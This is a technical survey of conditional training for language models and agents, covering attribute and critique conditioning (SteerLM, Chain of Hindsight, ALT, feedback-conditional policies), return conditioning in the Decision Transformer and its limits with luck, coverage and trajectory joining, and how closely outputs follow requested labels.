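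Researchers are still working on adjustable trade-offs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* adapts the same conditioning methods to make a single model's sensitivity to risk adjustable. *One Model for All* (2026) also aims for a single model that users can control across several objectives. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) combines steering with a form of preference optimization and small trainable additions to the network.

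Attribute ratings are also useful without conditional generation. In the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues combined three predicted attributes into one reward for PPO and for selecting DPO pairs:

$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

This approach uses the same ratings as SteerLM, but the developer chooses the trade-off before training and the user can no longer change it. SteerLM models given randomly chosen labels also generated some of the responses that people then rated. SteerLM's ability to produce many kinds of answers, including mediocre ones, helps here because a reward model must learn from examples of varied quality.

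## Conditioning on feedback written in words

A label doesn't have to be a token or a number. It can also be a sentence of feedback, as in these invented training strings for the ice question:

```
This answer is rude but correct. | Why does ice float? | It's less dense than water, as any child could tell you.
This answer is polite but wrong. | Why does ice float? | What a lovely question! Cold things rise.
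```

At inference, the user could write "This answer is polite and correct." Neither string has that label, so the model has to combine the politeness of one with the correctness of the other. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator drawing a surfing banana after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers.

A written critique can carry more information about a response than a reward token. One of five reward tokens carries at most $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, while one of 1,000 equally common critiques could carry up to 6.9 nats. As with any label in ordinary words, the model has also learned something about what the critique means during pretraining.

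The model's existing knowledge of what words mean should matter most when each label is rare. In the experiments on failed mathematics attempts, random strings worked as well as the labels "correct" and "incorrect", because there were only two labels and thousands of examples. A written critique may occur only once in the data, so the model can't learn what it means from repetition.

### Chain of Hindsight

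Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a bad and a good answer to the same prompt into one training sequence:

```
Why does ice float? Bad: Because cold things rise. Good: Ice is less dense than water.
```

The model learns to write the good answer with the bad one in its context. At inference, the prompt contains only the positive label. The feedback, such as "A good summary" and "a worse summary", came from templates filled in according to human ratings, so it carried no more information than the ratings.

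The loss excludes the feedback words, so the model isn't trained to write them. The paper's formula includes both answers in the loss, but its description of training mentions only the last one. If the loss included only the last answer, the model was never trained to write a good answer without a worse one before it, which it has to do at inference.

The paired format also lets the model lower its loss by copying from the earlier answer, since the two answers in a preference dataset are often similar. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid between 0% and 5% of the preceding tokens during training. Hiding so few tokens makes copying less reliable but still possible.

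They trained GPT-J and OPT models on human comparisons of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions. They then hired 75 people to compare the models' outputs with those of other methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: opponent | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
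| SFT | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Conditional SFT is the most informative comparison for Chain of Hindsight, because it also puts the feedback in the input but shows only one answer at a time. Most of Chain of Hindsight's advantage over it probably comes from pairing answers rather than from wording the feedback. When Liu and colleagues compared Chain of Hindsight with a version that had only binary labels, raters preferred the worded version in 15.1% of cases and the binary one in 10.6%, and saw no difference in the other 74.3%. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT.

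### ALT: phrases in place of reward tokens

ALT (alignment with textual feedback), introduced by Abadal Lloret and colleagues in 2024, follows Quark's loop but uses phrases instead of reward tokens. A feedback provider attaches a phrase to each response, and after the first round, the model generates responses with the best phrase placed before the prompt. The experiments used three kinds of feedback provider.

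| Source of the feedback | Possible labels | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic scores, ranked into five groups | "nontoxic" to "very toxic", or "Excellent" to "Horrible" | Toxicity, summaries |
| GPT-3.5, choosing from a list | Four phrases from "Harmless and very helpful" to "Harmful" | Dialogue |
| GPT-3.5, writing freely | Any sentence of at most ten words | Summaries |

The five-group labels are a good test of whether familiar words help, since "Excellent" carries the same information as Quark's top token. On summaries, with the same reward model and amount of data, replacing the tokens with phrases raised the average reward only from 3.52 to 3.58, but the model learned in fewer steps. The difference was larger when GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of a PPO model. The model trained with phrases won 50% of 1,000 comparisons and the one trained with tokens won 36%,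 a gap far too large to be due to chance. Phrases may help because the model responds to a familiar word sooner, which improves the samples in every later round.

Toxicity was also lower with phrases than with Quark's tokens, but this result is harder to interpret. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.082 on average with phrases and 0.148 with Quark's tokens. However, the Perspective API had changed since Quark's training, and only ALT trained on the version that produced both scores. ALT also trained for four times as many updates, though on smaller batches, and its loss rewarded randomness.

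During training with the list of four phrases, the number of "Harmless and very helpful" responses rose by 49% and the number of "Harmful" ones fell by 50%. Writing the same labels as numbers, as SteerLM does, worked less well.

Unlike single-word feedback, free feedback did not improve the summaries. After six rounds, the average reward was 2.82, compared with 2.89 before training, and GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to the original model's in 51% of cases. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more plausible is that the feedback was inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. The other is that longer feedback is harder to learn from, but the feedback sentences had at most ten words.

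### The feedback-conditional policy

In 2025, Luo and colleagues had more success with sentences, using a stronger judge and much stricter instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, to solve mathematics and general reasoning problems. The offline stage has three steps.

1. Sample eight responses to each problem. Drop the problem if all eight are right or all are wrong, and otherwise keep one correct and one incorrect response.
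2. Have GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write a critique of each response.
3. Train on both responses with the ordinary next-token loss, with the critique in front of the problem.

In the online stage, each problem gets a positive critique drawn at random from those collected earlier. The model writes four responses, and GPT-5-nano writes a new critique of each. Training then uses each new critique as the label for its response, as in SteerLM's bootstrapping.

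The comparison methods were rejection sampling, which is SFT on only the correct responses, and GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the same problem. GRPO's rewards were numerical scores that GPT-5-nano gave along with its critiques. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
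| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Offline training on critiques did slightly worse than rejection sampling, but after the online stage the method matched the best GRPO result on each set to within 0.3 points. That difference is negligible because one extra correct answer on either of the two 30-problem mathematics tests, repeated in every run, would raise the five-test average by 0.7 points.

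The experiment used scalar rewards in two places, although the paper's title says that the method needs none. Correctness determined which problems and responses entered the offline data, and GPT-5-nano's numerical scores determined which critiques counted as positive. GPT-5-nano also had the reference answer when it judged correctness, so "correct" in a critique conveys much the same information as an automatic answer check. No ablation used only "correct" and "incorrect" as labels, so we can't tell how much the rest of the critique contributed.

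The model learned to respond to the critiques. Luo and colleagues tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, conditioning it on four different critiques. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 63.8%.

| Requested critique | Accuracy | Responses containing code | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
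| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary chat version, scored between 76% and 78% whichever critique was in its prompt, so the sensitivity to critiques comes from training on them. But the trained model followed the style part of a request more reliably than the word "correct". When asked for a correct answer with superfluous code, it wrote plenty of code, and its accuracy was 15 points lower than with the positive critique.

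### Vague praise, specific criticism and leaking style

Critiques differ from other labels because a judge writes them about a finished response, while a user has to write one before the response exists. Praise is easy to write in advance, but it gives little information about the response. Suppose a judge labels every good response with one of 500 stock compliments, picked at random. Each good response then has a $1/500$ chance of receiving any particular compliment, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Requesting one of the compliments therefore has the same effect as requesting "good", although far fewer training examples have that label.

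Criticism tends to be more informative, but it often applies to only one response. GPT-3.5's feedback for ALT included "Lacks detail on the specific odor issue, but clear and concise" and "Lacks coverage of trip details and wife's perspective." Neither comment can be turned into a useful request for a summary of a different post. The model can still learn from them that summaries which lack detail are worse, but it has to separate this from the details specific to each post, such as the odor issue or the wife's perspective.

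Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by telling GPT-5-nano to describe the response only in adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong or how to improve it. The resulting critiques can apply to almost any problem, but they lack much of the extra information that was the reason for using sentences, and are close to SteerLM attributes written out in words.

Even a general critique can contain an unwanted preference. GPT-5-nano often praised responses for being concise, and the online stage used positive critiques as requests, so these requests were frequently for short answers. Responses became shorter over time and the training loss became unstable. Luo and colleagues think that concise responses led to more praise for concision, which made the next responses shorter. Repeated selection can amplify a small bias in this way. If each round shortened responses by 20%, ten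 rounds would leave 11% of the original length. After Luo and colleagues removed critiques that mentioned length, responses grew steadily longer, as they usually do when reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning.

Lower-quality critiques still produced most of the improvement. In a smaller configuration, replacing the reviewer's critiques with casual comments such as "I have no idea what you were trying to say" lowered average mathematics accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8%, compared with 27.0% for the untrained model. GPT-5-nano also wrote these comments and could see the reference answer, so real users' comments would probably be less reliable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that there is still no theory of when verbal feedback makes training more efficient.

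### Critiques without a request in 2026

Several methods from 2026 use critiques during training but leave them out of the prompt at inference. The critique describes an earlier attempt, and the model uses it to find out what to change. Specific details help with this. For example, a report of a division by zero on line 73, though useless as a request, helps a model repair that program.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model answer, read a critique and answer again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers improved the second one but hardly affected the first, which is the only one a user normally sees. They therefore train the model to produce the second answer directly from the original prompt.

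This requires a suitable baseline for the rewards. If 95% of second answers are correct, all eight in a group will be correct about two thirds of the time. Subtracting the group's average then gives every answer an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. If that average is 0.3, a correct second answer has an advantage of 0.7. They report that this method and another, which trains the model to predict the critique, outperformed GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

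Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second answer. They compute the probability of each token in the first attempt twice, with and without the feedback $f$ in the input, and use the difference as the token's advantage:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Conditioning on this feedback makes the tokens responsible for the mistake less probable and leaves most others almost unchanged. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage.

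With Qwen3-8B on a set of programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, versus 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback could include a correct program from another attempt as well as error messages, so the gain isn't due to the messages alone. On science and tool-use tasks without written feedback, Hübotter and colleagues used successful attempts instead, and the method still scored higher than GRPO (70.2% versus 66.6%).

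*MulFeRL* (2026) uses verbal feedback only on problems where every sampled answer fails. GRPO provides no learning signal on these problems because all the rewards are equal, but a critique can help the model produce a better answer to learn from. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses GRPO to train on both the draft and the revision, so that the model gets better at writing first drafts and using feedback. These models need no critique at inference, but users also can't choose among behaviors by writing different critiques.

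## Conditioning on returns over several steps

The labels discussed so far describe a complete response, and the requested label stays the same while the model writes. In a task with several steps, such as a game, the model can receive rewards along the way, so once it has earned part of the requested return, it should aim only for the rest. The return can also depend on events outside the model's control, which causes problems that rarely arise when a grader scores a single response.

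### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied conditional training to recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. They wrote each attempt, or trajectory, as a sequence with three items per step:

$$(\hat R_t,\,s_t,\,a_t),\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k$$

Here $s_t$ is the state (such as the image on the screen), $a_t$ is the action and $r_t$ is the reward. The return-to-go $\hat R_t$ is the return from step $t$ to the final step $T$. It is easy to compute once the attempt is over. A GPT-style transformer reads the most recent steps and learns to predict each action from the items before it.

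At inference, the user chooses the first return-to-go, and a program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the user asks for 10 and the rewards are 3, −1 and 4, the model's inputs are returns-to-go of 10, 7, 8 and 4. At each step, a perfectly trained model produces each action as often as that action occurs in recorded attempts that reached the same point and went on to earn the current return-to-go. This is the same reweighting as for complete responses, applied at every step.

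Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL). Q-learning estimates the return each action leads to and picks the action with the highest estimate. CQL makes these estimates deliberately pessimistic, since an agent that learns only from recordings cannot check them by trying the actions. On nine sets of robot recordings, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. The Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and CQL scored 104.

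The result most relevant to language models comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards until the final step for a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. On the recordings that included expert attempts, CQL's score fell from 111 to 9, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107.

Return labels again helped most when good examples were scarce, while filtering did just as well when data were plentiful. Across eight sets of robot recordings, imitating only the best 10% gave an average score of 57, slightly above the Decision Transformer's. On Atari, Chen and colleagues used only 1% of a standard collection of recordings, and the same filter scored 28 on Breakout, compared with 268 for the Decision Transformer.

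Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return. Achieved returns rose with requested ones on every task, and matched them almost perfectly on Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, got a much worse result for HalfCheetah. They requested returns from the benchmark's minimum to its maximum and measured the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores. On one set of HalfCheetah recordings, the Decision Transformer's error was 29 points. A model that scored 43 regardless of the request would have a similar error, about 30, if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100. On Hopper the error was between 11 and 17 points, so the request clearly affected the score. Differences in training or in the range of requests may explain why the two HalfCheetah results differ.

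### Lucky outcomes

Suppose an agent can gamble or play safe. The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so it averages $0.1\times10-0.9\times5=-3.5$. The safe choice always pays 1. Every recorded attempt with a return of 10 is a gamble that won, so a perfectly trained model asked for 10 always gambles, losing 3.5 on average. The losing gambles are also in the recordings, but they are labelled −5 and do not affect what the model does when asked for 10. More recordings would not help, because every attempt with a return of 10 would still be a gamble.

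Asking for a return of 1 solves the problem here, but only because the gamble never returns exactly 1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a second gamble that returns 1 about half the time and averages −2.5. If the recordings contain each action equally often, one third of the attempts that returned 1 took this gamble and two thirds played safe. A model asked for 1 gambles at the same rate, so its return averages −0.17.

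Paster and colleagues proved that a model trained this way can achieve an outcome $z$ reliably only if $z$ reveals nothing about the environment's chance events:

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)$$

The first gamble violates this condition. The chance of winning is 10% over all gambles but 100% among those with the label 10.

Their remedy, ESPER, uses an average return as the label instead of the return that a particular attempt happened to achieve.

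1. Sort the trajectories into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and another uses them to help predict the next state. The first network learns clusters that identify the agent's behavior but do not help the second network predict chance events.
2. Label each trajectory with the average return of its cluster.
3. Train the model on these labels.

In the example, winning and losing gambles end up in the same cluster, labelled −3.5. The highest label is then 1, and requesting it produces the safe choice.

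Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles. The best success rate was 57% with ordinary return conditioning, 70% with CQL and 81% with ESPER. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve ordinary return conditioning. ESPER's clustering may fail if the second network cannot learn to predict the environment reasonably well.

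Most earlier tests did not reveal the problem. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard robot tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so an agent can often repeat a successful attempt by repeating its actions.

### Determinism and coverage

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which the method comes close to the requested return. Their main result assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, in a task with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has three conditions:

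1. **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts earn exactly the requested return.
2. **Near-determinism.** After any action, the reward or next state differs from a fixed result with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. **Consistency.** The request falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

The average shortfall then satisfies

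$$\text{requested return}-\text{achieved return}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

For a task with 10 steps, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. If only 1% of attempts earn the requested return ($\alpha=0.01$), the limit rises to 10.2, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and there is no shortfall. Requesting the highest achievable return then gives an optimal policy, if the recordings contain that return and the user knows what it is.

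One of their examples shows that in some random environments, no requested return leads the model to act optimally. Suppose a good action earns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad action earns 1 with probability 0.1, but the recorded agent took the good action only 10% of the time. Good actions that earned 1 make up $0.1\times0.9=9\%$ of the attempts, and bad actions that earned 1 make up $0.9\times0.1=9\%$. A model asked for 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. This is better than the recorded agent's average of 0.18, but always taking the good action would average 0.9.

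Coverage is a problem even in deterministic environments, because real datasets are finite. In a 20-step task where the recorded agent picks one of two actions at random at every step, and only one is right, about one attempt in a million gets all 20 right. Return conditioning needs such attempts in its training data, unless the network generalizes from worse ones. Q-learning can find the best plan from a much smaller dataset in which every action appears at every step, because it learns the value of single steps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic $H$-step task for which return conditioning needs a number of recordings proportional to $10^{H/2}$.

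Return conditioning did better than one of the Q-learning methods tested on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations were good but not perfect, and there were too few for that Q-learning method to train stably. Its performance recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

### Joining trajectories

Suppose two recorded attempts start in the same place and pass through the same midpoint:

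| Attempt | Reward before the midpoint | Reward after the midpoint | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first half of A followed by the second half of B would earn 10. But both recorded attempts are labeled 5, so the model has no way to learn that A starts better. When asked for 5, it copies the first half of either one. If it copies A's, it receives 5, the program reduces the request to 0, and the model copies A's second half too. Either way, it earns 5 in total. A request for 10 matches no recorded attempt, so the model's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

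Q-learning finds the better combination because it calculates the value of an action from the best action available afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. From the midpoint, the best known continuation earns 5. The first half of A is therefore worth $5+5=10$, while the first half of B is worth only $0+5=5$.

Joining is even harder for the Decision Transformer because it conditions on earlier steps. If it followed A's first half and then received a request for 5 at the midpoint, it would have to continue with B's second half, a combination absent from its training data. A model conditioned only on the current state and the request would not have this problem.

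Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this difference in a simple navigation task. Some recordings led upward from the start, and others led from the left side to the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely, while a memoryless network did almost as well as Q-learning. But the memoryless network succeeded only because the usual behavior from the start led to a useful place. It also failed when recordings that went the wrong way were added.

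Joining trajectories matters a great deal on some standard tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze, and the recorded attempts rarely follow the whole best route. Yang and Zhang list success rates of 4.3% and 1.2% for the Decision Transformer on two sets of recordings from a medium-sized maze, compared with 71.2% and 70.0% for implicit Q-learning, another method that learns from recordings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the joining of trajectories the "central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

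### Single replies

A language model that writes a single reply avoids most of these difficulties. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. The reward arrives only at the end, so the return-to-go stays the same throughout the reply and one label at the start is enough. Luck can affect the score only if the grader is inconsistent.

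Strictly speaking, joining is not an issue either, because texts that begin differently never become identical later. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore expected return conditioning and Q-learning to perform similarly on single replies. Coverage is still necessary, since the model cannot reliably write a correct 20-step proof on request if the data contain almost no such proofs.

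Sodhi and colleagues tested return conditioning on three collections of customer conversations. They trained an 82-million-parameter GPT-2 model to imitate the human agents' replies, then used it to generate new ones. Each generated reply received a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply, according to an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model either on the successful replies alone or on all replies with a return label. At inference, they requested a return of 1 from the model trained with return labels.

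The table shows the share of replies that were close enough to the human reply. The percentages in the headings are the shares of the generated data used for fine-tuning.

| Conversations | Before fine-tuning | Successes only, 20% | Return label, 20% | Successes only, 80% | Return label, 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail customer service | 27.6% | 28.1% | 29.9% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
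| Travel and restaurants | 13.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Film tickets | 44.6% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% |

Conditioning on the return label beat filtering by an average of 1.4 points with 20% of the data and 0.4 points with 80%. With a larger, 355-million-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same on the retail conversations, at 33.4% and 33.1%. Human raters scored 100 examples for similarity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.36 for the return-conditioned replies, 2.27 for the filtered model's and 1.98 for the original model's. The published significance tests compare each method only with the original model, so return conditioning's small lead over filtering could be due to chance.

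The third method was ILQL, a form of implicit Q-learning for language models. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) proposed it and argued that learning from recorded data suits dialogue because practicing on real people is slow and expensive. ILQL estimates the value $V$ of the text so far and the value $Q$ of adding a particular token. It then multiplies the token's original probability by $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change.

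Sodhi and colleagues found that ILQL was better at ranking replies than at writing them, so they evaluated it only as a ranker of the original model's replies. Their results therefore do not settle whether Q-learning produces better replies. The reply ILQL ranked first was close enough to the human reply in 28.5% of retail conversations, compared with 25.7% for the return-conditioned model's ranking. On film tickets the two were nearly equal, at 43.9% and 44.2%. Return conditioning also beat PPO on all three collections, and it improved further on the retail conversations when Sodhi and colleagues sampled new replies in rounds, as in Quark.

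When each prompt gets one reply and the reward is 0 or 1, the return label is just a token that marks the reply as good or bad. The experiments therefore add to the evidence on labelling and filtering, but they do not test conditioning on a return over several turns.

### Conversations and tools

Over several turns, the environment includes the user, whose responses the model cannot predict exactly. Suppose a support assistant guesses the cause of a fault without asking questions. One time in ten the guess is right and the customer gives the highest rating, but the other customers are annoyed. If careful questioning usually earns a good rating but not the highest, most of the conversations with the highest rating will be ones where the assistant guessed and got lucky, and a model trained on them and asked for that rating will guess.

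Tools vary in how much randomness they add. A calculator always returns the same answer, but a search engine's results change and a website may fail to load. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treat the feedback at each turn as random, whereas *AgentGym-RL* (2025) assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Either assumption can be reasonable, depending on the task.

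Joining also becomes useful again, because two conversations with different transcripts can reach much the same situation halfway through. One may identify the customer quickly and then fail to solve the problem, while the other takes 20 messages to identify the customer and then solves the problem well. A model conditioned on the final rating has no direct way to learn that the first conversation began better.

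Return conditioning seems to be rare among recent language agents. The three agent papers above all use reinforcement learning, and their models receive only the task and the history, not a requested return. Reinforcement learning handles luck better because a gamble's wins and losses both change the probability of the same action, so over many attempts the losses count against it. Wang, Li and colleagues used the most similar method to return conditioning, adding success and failure markers to agents' trajectories. Luck probably mattered little in their mathematics experiments, since the agent's only tool was a calculator.

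A developer training a return-conditioned agent could reduce the effect of luck on the labels by simulating several continuations after each turn and labelling the turn with their average return. With enough simulations, the lucky guess would get a low label even in the conversation where it worked. This would take much more computation than labelling existing conversations, and the labels' accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

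### Q-ALIGN DT

Yang and Zhang addressed the weak response to requests directly. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a critic to the Decision Transformer. The critic is a second network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that follows from an action. During training, the method changes the requested return by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the critic's estimates for the actions chosen before and after the change, $Q$ and $Q^\delta$. The penalty for each step is

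$$L_{\text{align}}=\begin{cases}|Q^\delta-Q| & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,(Q^\delta-Q)<0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty applies only when the estimated value moves in the opposite direction to the request. If the request rises from 40 to 50 and the value of the chosen action falls from 38 to 35, the penalty is 3. If the value rises to 39, there is no penalty, even though 39 is still far below the requested 50. The penalty therefore keeps the values of the actions in the same order as the requests, but the model has to learn from the ordinary imitation loss how close those values should be to the requested ones.

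The critic learns from a version of the Q-learning rule. In place of the best next action, it uses the action that the model chooses when the method raises the request by a fixed amount $\Delta$:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s',\hat R+\Delta)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. With $\Delta=0$, the critic mostly learns the value of the recorded behavior. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized assumptions, a large enough $\Delta$ leads it to the value of the best behavior that uses only recorded actions. Since the critic works one step at a time, it can combine the good parts of different trajectories.

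The table gives averages over nine sets of robot recordings. The error is the gap between requested and achieved scores, and the last column is the score achieved when a high score is requested. QT is an earlier method that uses a critic to push the model toward high-value actions, whatever score is requested.

| Method | Error | Score at high requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
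| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT scores well but does not respond to requests for low returns, so its error is larger than the Decision Transformer's. Q-ALIGN DT improves on both measures. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from a change to the network that helps it use the return-to-go. Without that change, the error rises from about 9 to 13, which is still well below the Decision Transformer's. On the two datasets from the medium-sized AntMaze, Q-ALIGN DT succeeded in 85.6% and 76.2% of attempts.

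Yang and Zhang also tested whether a HalfCheetah model trained only on returns could run at particular speeds. They converted each speed into a requested return by linear interpolation. The total penalty for missing the target speed averaged 142 for Q-ALIGN DT and 765 for the Decision Transformer. The best method trained on the speed task itself, which was also given short expert demonstrations, reached 39.

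The penalty could also discourage the model from relying on luck. In the gambling example, an accurate critic values the safe choice at 1 and the gamble at −3.5, so a model that switches to the gamble when the request rises from 1 to 10 incurs a penalty of 4.5. But the imitation loss still teaches the model to gamble when asked for 10, and Yang and Zhang did not test the method on language tasks or in environments with much randomness. A conversational version would need a critic that can judge unfinished conversations, which is difficult to train reliably when the only reward comes at the end. Q-ALIGN DT already needed a specially prepared critic on AntMaze, where rewards are rare.

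## How closely outputs follow the request: extrapolation and entanglement

Yang and Zhang measured the gap between requested and achieved scores in robot experiments, and the same test works for text. The developer sends the same prompts with each value of the label, has a grader score the responses, and plots the achieved value against the requested one. The plot is a diagonal line if the model follows requests perfectly and a flat line if it ignores the label. Continuing the plot past the highest and lowest training labels tests extrapolation. The grader should also score attributes the request didn't mention, because a model that becomes less accurate whenever a user asks for brevity would still look perfect on a plot of length.

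### Toxicity on request

Dong and colleagues ran a small version of this test on SteerLM 43B. They took a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot and randomly drew 100 conversations from those with the most inappropriate replies. They then sent the opening messages to SteerLM at four toxicity settings and used the Perspective API to score its replies from 0 to 1.

| Requested toxicity | Average Perspective score |
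| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The average score rose with the label, but only by 0.04 across the label's whole range, and more than half of that rise came from the first step. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 on the same messages. The two scales differ, so a request for 9 need not produce a score of 0.9, but a reply that scores 0.10 is still fairly polite. Labels can have a much larger effect on toxicity. In Xu and colleagues' models, 6% of replies were flagged with the Safe token and 74% with the Unsafe token.

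Several things could explain SteerLM's weak response:

- Very toxic replies are probably rare in Open Assistant, whereas 30% of Xu and colleagues' Reddit data was unsafe.
- If Dong and colleagues kept the 9s for quality and helpfulness from their main evaluation, they were asking for excellent, helpful and very toxic replies, and the data may contain almost none.
- They also always picked the most likely next token in that evaluation. If they did so here, a label that made rude replies much more common could still leave a polite one as the most likely.
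- The labels imitate volunteers' ratings, and Perspective may measure something slightly different.

Dong and colleagues tested none of these. Their ablations changed the training data and measured only the overall quality of the answers. It would be easy to count the training examples with high toxicity labels, or to repeat the test with a lower requested quality and random sampling.

### Requests beyond the training range

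A model's response to a label outside the training range depends on how the label enters the network. If a developer trains with five reward tokens and then adds a sixth, the sixth has no learned meaning because its embedding was never trained. If the label is a number written as text, such as "Quality: 12", the model already knows the digits and has learned something about their order from pretraining, so it may continue the trend from 8 to 9. It may instead treat 12 as similar to 1. A model can also generalize from "helpful" to a phrase such as "exceptionally helpful".

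A third option is to feed the label in as a number that multiplies a learned vector, so that a value of 3 pushes the network three times as far in the same direction as a value of 1. *Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) tests this with an image generator trained only on the values 0 and 1 for "smiling". Values up to 3 gave sensible faces, and −1 gave a frown or an angry face, although no training label described either expression. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and smiles vary smoothly, whereas correctness, for instance, does not.

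Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured the drop for text in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*. They trained models to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews using only reviews with sentiment scores between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. One model, given the desired score as text, got past targets inside the training range (2.5 or 3.5) in 77% of cases, but past targets outside it (1.5 or 4.5) in only 22%. Part of this drop came from the training pairs, whose scores differed by less than 0.4 points, so the model was also never trained to make a large change.

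Their own method avoids unseen labels by making the request relative:

1. Hide a few words of a review and let a language model fill the gap.
2. Score both versions, and keep the pair if the scores differ by less than 0.4.
3. Train an editor to turn each version into the other, with a control token for "increase" or "decrease".
4. At inference, apply the editor ten times with the same token. Optionally, sample five edits each time and keep the one with the best score.

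Going from 3 to 4.5 takes at least four such edits, each no larger than those in training. The table shows how often the result passed the target, according to a classifier trained on the full range of scores.

| Method | Targets inside the range | Targets outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired score as a label | 77% | 22% |
| Repeated random edits, choosing by score | 66% | 32% |
| Repeated trained edits | 95% | 38% |
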